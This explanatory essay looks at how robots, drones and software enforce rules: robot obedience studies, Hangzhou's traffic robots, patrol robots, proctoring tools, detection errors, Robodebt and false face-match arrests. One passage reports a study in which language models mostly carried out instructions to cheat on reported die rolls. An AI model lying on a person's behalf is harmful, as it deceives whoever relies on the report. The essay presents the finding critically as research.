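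Sometimes people disagree with the request itself. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers sent a four-legged robot around a university campus and a park to find groups of people and ask them to keep their distance. *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* (2020) reports that about half of the people it interacted with followed its suggestions, and most of the others glanced at it and walked away. Chang and colleagues overstate this when they write that people "simply ignored" the robot. The city had no Covid patients at the time, and when the researchers asked people why they had ignored the robot, most said that the pandemic wasn't severe enough to require distance. They might have given a human steward the same answer.

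The researchers had chosen the robot's voice by showing videos to 218 adults. Viewers who heard the chosen voice gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 to a set of statements that included "I would follow the advice that the surveillance robot gives me." On the campus and in the park, only about half of people followed the robot's advice. They weren't the same people who watched the videos, but the gap is a reason for caution about experiments that ask people to imagine a robot.

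Chang and colleagues cite studies in which children refused to let a robot pass when it asked them to, and abused it. A robot can reduce the abuse by moving away, but then it can't do its job. Making it harsher has drawbacks too. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people found a punishing robot less likable and felt less safe around it.

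### A guard's uniform and a hidden operator

Edirisinghe and colleagues tried to make their robot acceptable by modelling it on a security guard. They interviewed three professional guards about managing queues, dressed the robot in a guard's uniform, and put it in front of a train ride at a children's event for ten days in spring 2022. It directed families to the end of the queue, made announcements and answered questions. It also corrected people who stood out of line or did not move up.

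The robot directed 2,421 of 2,486 visitors into the queue. It gave 54 warnings that the researchers counted as valid, and people obeyed 52 of them, some only after the robot repeated them. In the other two cases, visitors kept ignoring it and staff had to intervene. One mother sat on the ground near the end of the queue with her two children and ignored three warnings. She joined the queue when a staff member walked towards her.

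No other robot in these studies came close to this record, but this one had a lot of human help. An operator in another room had to approve every warning, and he rejected 39 of the software's 101 requests because the visitors had done nothing wrong. He also listened to visitors' questions and chose the robot's answers, because speech recognition didn't work well in the noise. The researchers calculate that the robot worked autonomously 97% of the time, but the other 3% includes all the time it spent on warnings.

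The setting also made obedience easy. A family that wants to ride the train loses nothing by standing in line. Event staff and five researchers were nearby. Some visitors said they would obey because others were watching. One mother said a robot's warning would annoy her if she were single, but she wanted to behave well in front of her children.

It is hard to tell how much the uniform contributed. Only 4 of the 66 visitors who found the robot's directions good enough to follow mentioned understanding its role from its appearance. People may respond to a uniform without mentioning it, so the effect could be larger. A comparison with the same robot out of uniform, or with a human guard in its place, would have been more informative.

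Of the 73 interviewed visitors who had received no warning, 43 said that a warning from a robot would be easier to accept than one from a person, often because it would be less offensive or carry no emotion. Six thought that a human's warning would be more powerful. Among the six interviewed people whom the robot had corrected, two found its warning easier to accept and one found it more uncomfortable, because he couldn't predict what the robot would say next. Four of the six said that they had obeyed because they realised they had made a mistake, so for them the robot worked as a reminder and needed little authority.

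A reminder works only if it is correct. *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) set three principles for an earlier shop robot, which were "zero erroneous admonishments", polite requests and a friendly impression. Many customers and staff liked that robot in a 13-day trial. A later robot in a hat shop made only friendly remarks about what customers were doing, in the hope that people would behave better if they knew it had noticed them. Edirisinghe couldn't tell whether it prevented any bad behaviour.

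There is some evidence that a robot reduces cheating more when it responds to cheating as it happens. Petisca and colleagues, whose earlier experiment compared a silent robot with a talking one, later tested a robot that intervened when a participant cheated. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that participants cheated less with this robot than with one that didn't respond to what they were doing.

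### Obedience without trust

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, asked people for their reasons for obeying a robot, rather than treating obedience as a sign of trust, as researchers often do. They showed 46 people videos in which an unfamiliar robot told the viewer to follow it during a fire alarm, to put an identity document on its back, or to unplug the internet cable of a faulty cleaning robot. They used two robots, one partly humanoid and about as tall as a person, and the other a small box on wheels.

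| Instruction | Would obey the humanoid robot | Would obey the small robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over an identity document | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug a cable | 66% | 88% |

The instruction mattered much more than which robot gave it. Neither robot was better at all three tasks. Some people thought the larger one's broad shoulders made it look like a police officer or a guide, which helped in the fire, while others found the small one cute and unthreatening. Several of the reasons people obeyed had little to do with trust in the robot, such as the place seeming trustworthy or the situation seeming unimportant.

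In a second study, 50 people ranked assurances that the robot might add to its instruction. For the fire and the cable, the most common first choice was to repeat the instruction without any assurance. For the identity document, the most common first choice, made by 15 of the 50, was an explanation that the robot had selected people at random. Officers in Queensland had told drivers much the same thing. An explanation may matter most when obeying is a personal burden and the person wonders why the enforcer has singled him out.

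### Authority from an institution and authority from behaviour

The robots that people obeyed most often were backed by an institution. The file-renaming robots represented a university, and the queue robot wore a guard's uniform at an event with staff. Chang and colleagues describe an android built to look like a famous professor, which persuaded participants to take a memory stick from a hidden box and shred documents. Its influence depended on participants knowing what the professor had achieved.

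Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot could get people to obey through its behaviour alone, which they call authoritative presence. They began by interviewing 11 researchers who had secretly controlled robots in experiments. These operators keep the robot's conversation simple and its delays short, move it steadily, and have it react only to things it could plausibly see, so that participants won't suspect a person is controlling it.

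In the new design, by contrast, the robot chatted freely, paused between half a second and five seconds before replying, moved unevenly, and commented on what people did while its back was turned. Chang and colleagues expected this to suggest either very advanced AI or a human who might be watching.

An online experiment reported in 2025 involved 942 people in Taiwan. Participants watched videos of the robot Pepper guiding a visitor through a history museum, with either new behaviours or its usual limited ones, and imagined that they were the visitor. Pepper then made four requests, and participants answered yes or no to each.

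| Request | Limited robot (472 people) | Robot with the new behaviours (470 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Help it fill in a questionnaire | 468 (99%) | 464 (99%) |
| Walk with it to its charger | 315 (67%) | 329 (70%) |
| Donate 1,000 yen to robot research | 457 (97%) | 464 (99%) |
| Listen to an advertisement | 432 (92%) | 464 (99%) |

Chang and colleagues report that people agreed to an average of 3.53 requests with the new behaviours and 3.42 without them (*p* = .047). The counts in the table give slightly higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, so one set of figures must contain an error. The gap is about the same in both, and more than half of it comes from the advertisement.

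Unexpectedly, people rated the robot with the new behaviours as having less authority, at 3.87 on a seven-point scale against 4.09. They also thought it no more likely that a person was controlling it. People who rated the robot's authority higher agreed to more requests, and the researchers estimated that the new robot's lower rating reduced the number of requests people agreed to by about 0.02. Something else about its behaviour raised the number by 0.13, for a net gain of 0.11.

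Chang and colleagues think the question measured the wrong kind of authority. Participants rated how much they felt "the presence of an authority in the room", and many may have thought of the museum. Some wrote that the robot could make requests because it represented the museum, which it did equally in both versions. On this account, the new behaviours gave the robot an authority of its own, which the question did not measure. Its hesitant replies and uneven movement may also have lowered the rating by making it look less like an official guide.

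This is possible, but it assumes the result that the experiment was supposed to show. If authoritative presence doesn't appear in people's ratings of authority, the only evidence for it is that they obeyed, and they could have obeyed for other reasons. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have liked a robot that held a proper conversation. Participants called the limited version cold and rigid, and found the other one interesting. Someone may agree to listen to an advertisement because they like the guide, without thinking that the guide has any right to ask.

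The experiment's format raises further doubts. Nearly everyone agreed to donate 1,000 yen, which few museum visitors would do if a robot asked for real money. Visitors who said yes saw a 30-second video of themselves carrying out the request, while those who said no saw a 4-second refusal. The researchers meant the longer video to discourage people from saying yes, but several participants said they were curious to see what would happen, which gave them a reason to agree. The video that introduced the new behaviours was also longer, at 130 seconds against 84, which gave people more time to warm to the robot. Because all four behaviours appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

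The two kinds of authority would be easier to separate in a real museum. Researchers could have the same robot ask visitors for something that takes a few minutes, with or without a guard's uniform and with or without the new behaviours. If the uniform had the larger effect, a city could get more people to obey a robot by making clear who sent it, even if the robot said little. If the behaviours mattered more, anyone who built a convincing enough robot could get people to follow its orders without having any right to give them. Chang and colleagues compare their method to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use to make people cooperate.

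## Robots and software now enforcing rules

The traffic robots in Hangzhou combine the two kinds of authority that the museum experiment failed to separate. They wear a police cap and work alongside police officers, and they can talk with anyone who stops.

### How the Hangzhou robots work

SUPCON Information, a local technology firm, builds the robots, and the city's traffic police helped develop them. Each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and rolls on four wheels. The developers studied 28 junctions and collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data before settling on the design, according to the newspaper People's Daily.

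A computer inside the robot uses cameras and radar to look for people riding without a helmet, carrying a passenger on an e-bike, stopping over the line or crossing on red. When it finds a breach, the robot reminds the person up to three times before sending a record to the traffic police.

A rider waiting over the line at a red light may be there long enough to hear all three reminders, but one who rides through on green without a helmet will probably be gone after the first. The threat of a record therefore applies mainly to people who stop.

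The robot uses image-recognition software to detect breaches. It uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies, to talk with people who tap "Talk to Me" on its touchscreen. They mostly ask for directions. The robot doesn't issue fines, so a rider gains nothing by giving it a good excuse.

Until September, each robot could watch only one side of its junction. An upgrade now lets it turn round and vary the time it spends at each post. *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* (王 and 李, 2026) describes one that told e-bike riders to its east to move back behind the line, then turned west to hurry pedestrians across.

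The robot also responds when people obey. At a robotics show in Beijing in July, a presenter pretended to cross on a red light, then stepped back, and the robot gave a thumbs-up and said thank you, according to 王, 郑 and 李 (2026), in *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安*. The police script in Queensland also ended with thanks, but nobody has tested whether thanks from a robot have any effect.

### What the 40% figure is worth

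Fifteen of these robots have worked in Hangzhou since 1 May 2026. In August, SUPCON told Reuters that they had given more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. In a story published on the news site AsiaOne, Reuters said it could not verify the figures and that the traffic police did not respond to its request for comment.

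By mid-September, the police were reporting more than 230,000 warnings by the robots, or about 110 a day for each robot (盛 and 李, 2026, *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*). The robots are on duty for more than nine hours a day (骆 and 李, 2026, *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了*), so each gives a warning about every five minutes.

The number of warnings doesn't show how many people obeyed, because a rider who ignores the robot may get three warnings and one who obeys at once still gets one. The total also depends on how busy the junction is and how well the software detects riders, which rain and strong sunlight can affect.

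The 40% fall is a claim about behaviour, but it is unclear what SUPCON compared. Robots can't count breaches from before they arrived, so SUPCON must have compared either their first weeks with later ones or their counts with figures from another source, which might have missed more breaches or fewer.

Figures published in June show 647.7 hours of robot service and one warning every 1 minute 43 seconds. That is only about 43 hours per robot, or five days' work, so the figures probably describe the Labour Day holiday, when the robots started. If the comparison starts in May, the holiday crowds distort it, because breaches near West Lake would have become less common after the holiday with or without robots.

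It is unclear from the published totals whether breaches have fallen since then. If both totals were up to date when published, the robots gave about 1,500 warnings a day until 20 August and about 2,300 a day over the next four weeks. But if the August total was already three weeks old, the rate fell from about 1,850 a day to about 1,330.

SUPCON reported no figures for similar junctions without robots. The invented figures below illustrate why that matters. In every row, the number of riders without helmets at the robots' junctions falls by 40%, from 200 to 120 per 1,000.

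| What else happened | Change at comparison junctions | Apparent effect of the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 → 200 | 80 fewer per 1,000 |
| A police campaign across the city | 200 → 150 | 30 fewer per 1,000 |
| Helmets were becoming normal anyway | 200 → 120 | None |
| Bareheaded riders moved to the comparison junctions | 200 → 240 | 120 fewer per 1,000, which is too high |

Helmet use can be high without robots. Beijing's transport commission reported that 95% of riders at 100 key junctions wore helmets in the first half of 2026 (北京日报, *北京发布交通综治半年“成绩单”，重点路口非机动车头盔佩戴率达95%*, 2026). Its account of the city's traffic measures doesn't mention robots. Beijing brought in its helmet requirement during those months, and a national trend towards helmets could have affected Hangzhou too.

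A proper randomised trial would place robots at 15 of 30 similar junctions, which would take about as many robots as Hangzhou already has. Fixed cameras or human observers would have to count helmets the same way at every junction, before and after the robots were introduced. Some of the comparison junctions should be far enough from the robots that displacement wouldn't affect them.

If helmet use at a typical junction drifts up or down by about 8 percentage points over a few months for unrelated reasons, the difference between two groups of 15 junctions would have a standard error of about 3 points. The trial would usually detect an effect of 8 points or more but often miss one of 3 points.

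The robots are on wheels, so the city could also move them to new junctions at random every few weeks and see whether riders kept wearing helmets at the old ones. A third group of junctions could have a human assistant who can remind riders but not fine them. That comparison matters to the police because the robots are supposed to take over this work from people.

### More cities, and robots that walk

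SUPCON had nearly 50 robots in about eight cities in August and expected to have close to 200 by the end of the year. *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026), from the same month, reported traffic robots in more than 20 cities, a figure that may include other makers' robots. Xingchen Tongyong, another maker, started a trial at a junction in Changsha on 18 November (郭, 2026, *智能“新警员”上岗*). Its robot reminds riders about helmets and passes accidents and disputes to officers (望城发布, 2026, *交管机器人在望城街头“上岗”！*).

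In Tongxiang, a city near Hangzhou, a robot blows a whistle and signals riders to go back when they cross the line. According to a local police officer cited in *升级版机器人交警“上岗”世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (魏 and 顾, 2026), the robot and one officer can now run a junction that used to need two or three officers. In Hangzhou, 骆 and 李 report a 30% to 50% cut in police workload at key junctions during peak hours. Neither account explains how the saving was measured.

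Shanghai tried two robots near an exhibition hall in July. They gave spoken warnings, and the police now want to develop them to help with on-the-spot enforcement, according to 上海发布's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026). If an officer at the junction began fining riders the robot had pointed out, passers-by would see that people who ignore it get fined. In the earlier example of a rider learning from other riders, one such fine was enough to restore the threat.

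In October 2026, the robot maker DEEP Robotics tested a walking robot, the DR02, at several busy places in Hangzhou. 王 watched it start work at a junction where officers were already on duty (*“你已越线，请退后”西湖景区来了人形机器人*, 2026). Staff brought it in a box and spent half an hour setting it up, and one of them steered it over the crossing and back. It told riders to put on helmets and move back behind the line. According to InternetUA's *Помічники поліції. У Китаї гуманоїдні роботи допомагають регулювати рух* (2026), the robots issued no fines and their use in Hangzhou was still an experiment.

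On 1 November, walking robots based on the DR02 patrolled around a stadium at the Hangzhou Marathon. Their maker says they can follow preset routes and cover places that fixed cameras can't see (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*). Legs let a robot step off a kerb or climb stairs, so it could follow a person to more places. But these robots have no power to hold anyone, and their top speed of 1.5 metres per second is well below an e-bike's.

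### Patrol robots in New York, California and Singapore

New York City began leasing a patrol robot for the Times Square subway station in September 2023. The K5, made by the Californian firm Knightscope, is a rolling, rounded cone that weighs nearly 400 pounds (180 kg). It recorded video and had a button that connected passengers to a person, but it didn't use facial recognition and couldn't make an arrest. The mayor, Eric Adams, promoted it as costing about $9 an hour, below the minimum wage.

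The trial ended within about five months. The New York Times described the robot's last days in *Goodbye for Now to the Robot That (Sort Of) Patrolled New York's Subway* (2024). The K5 couldn't use stairs, and police officers had to accompany it, so the city paid for the officers as well as the lease. Passengers who saw an officer next to the robot had no reason to respond to the robot. Even if the city had counted crimes carefully, a trial of one robot in one station with officers beside it could not have shown the robot's own effect.

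In 2019, a woman in a park in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on another K5 during a fight. The robot told her to step out of the way, then rolled on, playing a tune and stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. The button wasn't yet connected to the police, NBC News reported in *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). People might reasonably have expected a robot with "Police" on its side to summon an officer. Anyone who saw the incident would have learned that it didn't, much as the riders in the helmet example learn from unpunished breaches.

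Singapore's home affairs technology agency tested two robots called Xavier for three weeks in September 2021 in the busy centre of Toa Payoh, a public-housing town. The robots looked for smoking in prohibited places, illegal street trading, badly parked bicycles and gatherings that broke the Covid-19 limits. They displayed messages to the public and alerted a control centre, whose staff could send officers. The agency aimed to reduce the number of officers needed for foot patrols. Three weeks in one place was long enough to test whether the robots could get through a crowd and recognise breaches, but too short to show whether people smoked less.

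Singapore has nevertheless expanded its use of robots. In 2023, the police announced that two patrol robots had been working at Changi Airport since April and that more would follow. Officers can speak through the robots' loudspeakers, and the public can press a button to reach the police. The airport has smooth floors, lifts and a police unit close by, so the robots avoided the stairs that stopped the K5 in New York and the missing connection to the police in Huntington Park.

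In these places, practical problems and staffing seem to have mattered more than any measured effect on behaviour. None of the trials compared randomly chosen sites with and without a robot.

### Drones with loudspeakers

A drone can reach people faster than a ground robot and doesn't have to stay on pavements, but it can't physically stop anyone either. During the Covid-19 outbreak in early 2020, Chinese officials used drones to tell people to wear masks and go home. In one widely shared video, an operator spoke through a drone to an elderly woman in Inner Mongolia, who looked up at it and set off for home. Clips like this show that the method can work, but officials are unlikely to publish clips of people ignoring the drone.

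The voice came from a person who could see the woman and reply to her. A speaking drone like this lets a police officer enforce rules from farther away. Its operator can judge an excuse and, unlike an officer using a fixed loudspeaker, follow someone.

The Paris police also flew drones with cameras and loudspeakers to enforce the lockdown. On 18 May 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the state to stop because the drones could zoom in far enough to identify people, and no regulation allowed the police to process such personal data. The court didn't consider whether the drones made people keep their distance.

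Drones have spread most in emergency response. In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from rooftops in response to calls for help, and many other American forces have copied them. A pilot often sees the scene before any patrol car arrives, and Chula Vista's police report that this has let them close thousands of calls without sending a car, though some of those calls would have needed no action anyway. The drones address one of the problems Newark had with its street cameras, because a drone is on its way while a report would otherwise be waiting in a queue.

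### Supervisors without a body

Algorithmic management means using software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers, which human managers used to do. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include both firms that only log working hours and firms whose software issues warnings.

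Amazon's warehouses used a much stricter version. Workers scan each item they handle, so the software records how fast each of them works and when they stop. Documents that The Verge published in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019) show that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. One Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year, more than a tenth of its full-time staff. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

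Software can monitor warehouse workers without patrols because the workers carry the scanners. The monitoring is continuous, so they have no unwatched period like the one a thief gets when a patrol leaves.

Software can flag signs of theft that an inspector would struggle to see. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to find suspicious patterns in waiters' bills, such as items cancelled after the customer had paid in cash. Theft fell, though the saving was small. Revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because waiters who had less chance to steal put more effort into selling food and drink. Owners decided when to install the software, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the rise.

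*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examines a similar system in 71 hospital units. Staff wore badges, and sensors recorded whether they washed their hands when they were supposed to. Handwashing rose substantially when monitoring began, but fell below its original level after monitoring ended.

The hospital result is a warning for SUPCON, whose robots are supposed to prevent bad habits from forming. Years of monitoring didn't give the hospital staff a lasting habit and may have weakened their own reasons for washing their hands. Riders hear a reminder only now and then, so they may be less likely than hospital staff to depend on it.

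### Reporting to a machine

Much enforcement relies on what people report about themselves, such as hours worked or goods to declare. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested whether people lie more when a machine takes the report. In two experiments, 866 people each tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, some to a person and others to a machine. The more often they reported the winning side, the more they earned.

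As in the dice experiment with the silent and talking robots, a group that reports winning clearly more than half the time must include some cheats. If one group reported an average of 5.3 wins out of ten and another reported 5.9 (invented figures), the second would have cheated three times as much, because chance alone would give 5. Cohn and colleagues found that people who reported to a machine cheated about three times as much as those who reported to a person.

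Giving the machine human features, such as a voice, made no difference. People who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim unlikely results. An honest player wins nine or more tosses out of ten only about once in 93 tries, so someone who claims nine to another person may worry about looking like a liar. A machine can calculate the same odds, but participants seemed not to worry about looking dishonest to one. This fits a student's remark that the robot beside the snacks was only a robot. It is also firmer evidence than the 60-person trial of a desktop robot, which suggested the opposite.

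In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to report to a person or a machine, and the more dishonest ones tended to choose the machine. A tax office that offers both a website and a counter might therefore find more fraud on the website even if using the website led nobody to cheat.

Language models may change this by giving people an agent that can cheat for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies, many using a die-rolling task that paid more for higher numbers. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls. More than 84% cheated when they could leave the reporting to a program and only set its goal, anywhere between accuracy and profit, without having to ask it to lie.

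Other participants wrote plain-language instructions for either a person or a language model. The models mostly carried out instructions to cheat fully, while the people mostly refused. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't end it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. A worker who has an agent fill in his timesheet for a software supervisor could take advantage of both effects, since no person would tell the lie or receive it.

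A much larger experiment on machines that question people had a more favourable result. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by a voice agent built on a language model, or by whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later.

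Given a choice, 78% of applicants chose the agent, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. This partly resembles the choice dishonest participants made in the coin experiment, though applicants may prefer a machine because they are nervous rather than because they plan to lie. The interviews also left less room for cheating, because applicants had to show how well they spoke.

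### Resistance to being monitored by software

Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by people and by software in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In the first of their four experiments, 107 people recalled being monitored by one or the other. Those who recalled software felt they had had less freedom and reported a stronger wish to resist.

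In two further experiments, with 157 and 117 people, participants had to come up with ideas, for example for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an AI system supposedly monitored them. Partway through, the monitor told them they were producing too few ideas. Participants in the AI groups criticised the monitoring more often and produced fewer ideas. In one experiment, more than 30% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of the group monitored by a human.

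Both sent much the same message, so the difference came from what participants believed about the sender. A person who says you are too slow may have noticed that the task is hard, while people may expect software only to count ideas. Tension also makes people worse at generating ideas, so the drop in output may not carry over to scanning parcels or wearing a helmet.

The fourth experiment suggests a remedy. When 814 people imagined working in a call centre, software bothered them less if its purpose was to help them improve rather than to judge them. In a real job, though, an employer could describe any monitoring as helpful, and workers would soon find out whether it led to warnings. Hangzhou's robots may have an advantage because they usually only give a reminder.

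Schlund and Zitek measured intentions, criticism and output in short sessions, and Cohn and colleagues measured lies about coin tosses. Neither study shows how people behave after months under a software supervisor, when they have learned which of its threats are real. By then, some will have learned to satisfy the software without doing the work, like the participants who kept renaming files for a robot but did it very slowly.

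### Remote exams

Universities use remote proctoring software to supervise students who take exams at home. Most systems record the student through a webcam, restrict what the computer can do and flag suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen. A person may watch live, review the flagged parts later or not watch at all. Cheating gives universities a reason to want some supervision. Newton and Essex (2023), in *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, pooled surveys in which about 45% of students admitted to cheating in an online exam.

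*Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) compared tests with and without proctoring software among 147 students in nine sections of an online course on medical terms. Students scored 17 points lower on proctored tests and finished them sooner. The most likely reason is that they cheated less, since medical terms are easy to look up but doing so takes time. Being recorded may also have made students nervous or rushed, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

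The software may deter students without catching them. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) had 30 volunteers take an exam monitored by Proctorio and told six of them to cheat. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, they report that Proctorio flagged none of the six and a human reviewer found only one. They compare the software to a placebo, which works because people believe in it.

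Six cheats are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and because they had been told to cheat, they had time to prepare and nothing to fear. Students cheating in real exams may be clumsier. If the software does work like a placebo, though, its effect should fade as students learn from one another that nobody was caught. It should fade faster than the effect of a patrol in a busy station, because students on the same course sit several exams together and can talk after each one.

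## False accusations, appeals and responsibility

Proctorio missed cheats, but a detector can also accuse innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 e-bike riders pass a robot and 50 of them have no helmet. The robot's detector is right 95% of the time, both for riders with helmets and for riders without. On average it warns 47.5 of the 50 offenders. It also warns 5% of the 950 riders with helmets, which is another 47.5 people, so half of its warnings are wrong.

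The share of wrong warnings depends on how many riders break the rule, even though the detector stays the same.

| Riders without helmets, per 1,000 | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

In general, if *b* is the share of riders without helmets, *h* the chance that the detector catches one of them, and *f* the chance that it flags a rider who has a helmet, the wrong share is

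*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *h* × *b*].

Beijing reported that 95% of riders at its key junctions wore helmets, so the middle row is realistic. As a robot persuades more people to wear helmets, a larger share of its warnings will be wrong. If helmet use rises from 70% to 95%, correct warnings fall from 285 to 47.5 and wrong ones rise from 35 to 47.5.

### What "over 95% accuracy" leaves open

SUPCON says its Hangzhou robots are over 95% accurate, according to CP24. That could mean that the robots judge 95% of all riders correctly, that they catch 95% of offenders, or that 95% of their warnings are deserved. Under the first meaning, a detector that never warned anybody would be 95% accurate in a city where 95% of riders wear helmets. Only the third meaning would help a rider judge how far to trust a warning.

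A more cautious detector than the one in the example might flag only 1 helmeted rider in 1,000 but miss 40% of offenders. Among 1,000 riders with 50 offenders, it would warn 30 offenders and about 1 innocent rider. Its overall accuracy would be about 98%, and only 3% of its warnings would be wrong. A city has to choose between missing more offenders and accusing more innocent people, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector makes each error.

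Small error rates also add up for people who pass often. A helmeted commuter who rides past the robot 40 times a month would expect two wrong warnings at a 5% error rate. If the errors were independent, she would have an 87% chance of at least one. But the same riders probably get most of the wrong warnings, because a helmet that looks like a sun hat one day will look like one the next. Repeating the check, as a robot does when it gives several reminders before filing a record, removes errors caused by a passing shadow but not those caused by the helmet.

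### Three ways to answer an accusation

If an officer mistakes a rider's helmet for a hat and stops her, she can tap the helmet to show what it is, and the officer can drop the matter on the spot.

Someone fined by post learns of the fine weeks later and has to contest a camera's record of a day they may not remember. Their best evidence is often the authority's own photograph. Staff at the authority can cancel the fine, and if they refuse, the person can go to court.

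If a robot at a junction warns someone aloud, everyone waiting there hears it. The person can protest, but the robot has no power to let them off. If it files a record, a police officer who has never met them will judge it. The officer may discard the record without the person ever knowing it existed. If the officer acts on it, the person is in much the same position as someone who receives a fine by post.

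| Route | Who can correct the error | When | Cost to the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer at the roadside | The officer | Within seconds | A short delay |
| Fine by post | Staff at the authority, then a court | Weeks or months later | Hours of effort, perhaps a day's pay or a lawyer |
| Robot that warns and files a record | The officer who reads the record | After she has gone | Embarrassment at once, and the costs of a postal fine if the officer acts |

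The officer's advantage depends on whether he listens to the person accused. Robert Dillon, who is suing over his arrest, lives five hours from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and told police that he had never been there, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group that represents him. The group says a search of number-plate records also found no sign of his car near the restaurant where the suspect was a regular. It says police left these facts out of their warrant application and arrested him based on a face match.

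### A phone on the windscreen

A driver in Brisbane named Anthony had his phone in a holder on the windscreen, which Queensland law allows. A camera that uses AI flagged him, and he received a fine of A$1,161 and four penalty points, a third of his licence. The notice alleged that the phone was on his lap, although both photographs on it showed the phone in the holder, as Mulach reports in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?*

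Anthony could have emailed the state's revenue office to ask for a review, but he thought he would have to go to court. The office withdrew the fine after Mulach's outlet, CarExpert, looked into the case. In the Netherlands, a driver was fined for scratching his head, and the person who checked the photograph confirmed the fine. He faced a wait of up to 26 weeks for a decision on his appeal (East Coast Radio's *AI traffic cam gets it wrong, motorist fined R7,000*).

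In an Australian court, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows a phone, a lawyer told the car site carsales. But the driver has to pay to contest the fine. Suppose an innocent driver has an 80% chance of winning, loses A$300 in wages by going to court and pays a lawyer A$1,500. Contesting costs A$1,800 plus a 20% risk of the A$1,161 fine, or about A$2,030 on average. Paying the fine is much cheaper, if he can accept the points. Almost nobody would take a day off work to contest a 30-yuan helmet fine, so a city can infer very little from a low number of appeals about how many small fines are wrong.

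### Debts calculated by averaging

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Welfare recipients report their income every two weeks, but the tax office holds totals for longer periods, so the scheme spread each total evenly over the period.

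Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. This averaging method was predictably wrong for anyone with uneven earnings, unlike a camera that occasionally mistakes a wallet for a phone.

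A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found in 2023 that a government scheme had wrongly claimed A$1.7 billion from 433,000 people, an average of about A$3,900 each. The government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them before the Federal Court declared the scheme unlawful in 2019 (China Daily, 2025). The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused several suicides (TRT World, 2025).

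People could appeal, and some won. Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against such rulings, so the rulings settled individual cases without leading to a public judgment from a higher court, and the scheme continued. A successful appeal corrects the method as well as one person's result only if somebody with power over the method has to act on what the appeal reveals.

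In November 2020 the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest (The Conversation). The victims' lawyers reopened the case after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, by which time some of them will have waited more than a decade.

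### Arrests after a face match

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent about six months in detention after police in North Dakota suspected her of stealing from banks there. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports her account from a $10 million lawsuit. An investigator ran the photograph on the thief's fake identity card through face-recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media as a possible lead. She had never been to North Dakota, and by her account her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the security footage.

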